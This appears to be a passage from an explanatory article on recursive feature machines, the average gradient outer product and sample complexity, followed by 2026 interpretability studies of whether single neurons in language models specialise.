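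They explain why the ansatz usually works by calculating both matrices for a kernel predictor whose kernel depends on the inner product of the inputs. Both matrices sum the same terms over pairs of training inputs, but with different weights, so they tend to be similar.

The theorem holds wherever the gradient is zero, including at W = 0, where both sides are zero. So it cannot show by itself that a network has found the right directions, and it does not describe how the weights reached a point with zero gradient. It also requires weight decay, because the right-hand side divides by λ.

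### One round of a recursive feature machine

The ansatz led to the recursive feature machine, an algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. It starts with a standard kernel K, such as the Gaussian kernel, and a d × d matrix W equal to the identity. Each round has three steps.

1. **Fit.** Run kernel ridge regression with the kernel K(Wx, Wx′). The result is a predictor $\hat f(x) = \sum_i c_i K(Wx, Wx_i)$.
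2. **Differentiate.** Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at every training input. The formula for K gives it directly, so backpropagation is unnecessary. Average the outer products to get the AGOP.
3. **Reweight.** Replace W by $(\mathrm{AGOP})^{s/2}$, so that $W^TW$ equals $(\mathrm{AGOP})^s$, as in the ansatz.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1 and the label depends on one of them. Before the first round, that coordinate contributes 0.1% of the squared distance between two typical inputs. Suppose the first fit is poor, but its AGOP has an eigenvalue of 1 along the relevant coordinate and 0.01 along the others. With s = 1, the reweighting shrinks the irrelevant coordinates tenfold, which raises the relevant one's contribution to about 9%. By the spiked-covariate theorem, the next fit behaves as if the input had about 10 dimensions, so learning a degree-4 piece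 takes on the order of 10,000 examples instead of a trillion.

The method improves on fixed kernels when learning sparse parities. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran five rounds of it with a Gaussian kernel on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits among 50, and it found the relevant bits each time. The last column of the table applies the earlier dimension bound to their sample sizes.

| Relevant bits | Examples | Possible parities | Largest share of a parity that a fixed kernel can learn, on average |
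|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,225 | 41% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 19,600 | 26% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 230,300 | 22% |

On real data, the gains are smaller. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that recursive feature machines matched or beat the best known methods on two collections of more than 150 tabular data sets. Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the test on 120 of them and measured an average accuracy of 83.7% for a Laplace kernel without reweighting, 85.1% for the recursive feature machine, and 85.2% for a version that uses their convergence equation in place of the AGOP. But these tables have only about 29 input columns on average, so the results are a weak test of savings in high dimensions.

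Recursive feature machines also do worse than networks on some tasks. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, trained both models on addition and multiplication modulo 61. The recursive feature machine did worse than the network when some training labels were wrong or some kinds of example were much more common than others. Transforming the training labels first narrowed or closed the gap, and in some cases the recursive feature machine then did better than the network.

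### Why a poor predictor can still find the subspace

A recursive feature machine can work where the neural feature ansatz fails, because it only needs the AGOP of its own predictor to point in useful directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* gives conditions under which this happens in the first round. The inputs are uniform ±1 vectors of dimension $d$, and the label is a polynomial of a few directions plus noise. If the polynomial's terms of degree at most $p$ involve every relevant direction, slightly more than $d^p$ examples are enough for the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP to recover the subspace.

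For the link function $He_2 + He_4$ in 1,000 dimensions, a kernel finds the hidden direction from somewhat more than a million examples, but it needs on the order of a trillion to predict the degree-4 part.

The relevant directions must also be spread over many coordinates. With ±1 inputs, the square of a single coordinate is always 1, so it carries no information. The theorem covers only the first fit and the first AGOP, not the later rounds. In the paper's experiments, recursive feature machines found the subspace well before their prediction error became small, and further rounds reduced the error.

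This helps explain why the method works, but only on synthetic data. On a real data set, the AGOP shows which directions a predictor uses. The label may also depend on directions that the predictor missed.

### Single neurons in language models

In a language model the true directions are unknown, so researchers cannot measure specialisation by neurons' overlaps with them. Instead, they check whether one short description covers what a neuron does. This gives evidence about whether neurons specialise, but not about whether labels depend on a few input directions. Most of these neurons also receive features computed by earlier layers, rather than the raw input.

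For years, the common view was that most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers on a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that better tools and newer models give the opposite result. Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two *poles*, and estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

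Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running internal state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for two inputs with little else in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two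 unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. So having specialised neurons does not mean that one neuron is enough for each fact. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

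In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, and another model could use a description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

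A model can use a small share of its neurons per token and still use a large number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number needed per token rose with model size in all four families of models without mixture-of-experts blocks.

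| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A neuron can have a single function and still be one of 286,000 that matter for a token, so these counts are consistent with Cammarata. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate, but in two other mixture-of-experts models it found that neurons in expert blocks look selective partly because the model sorts tokens before they reach those blocks. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.
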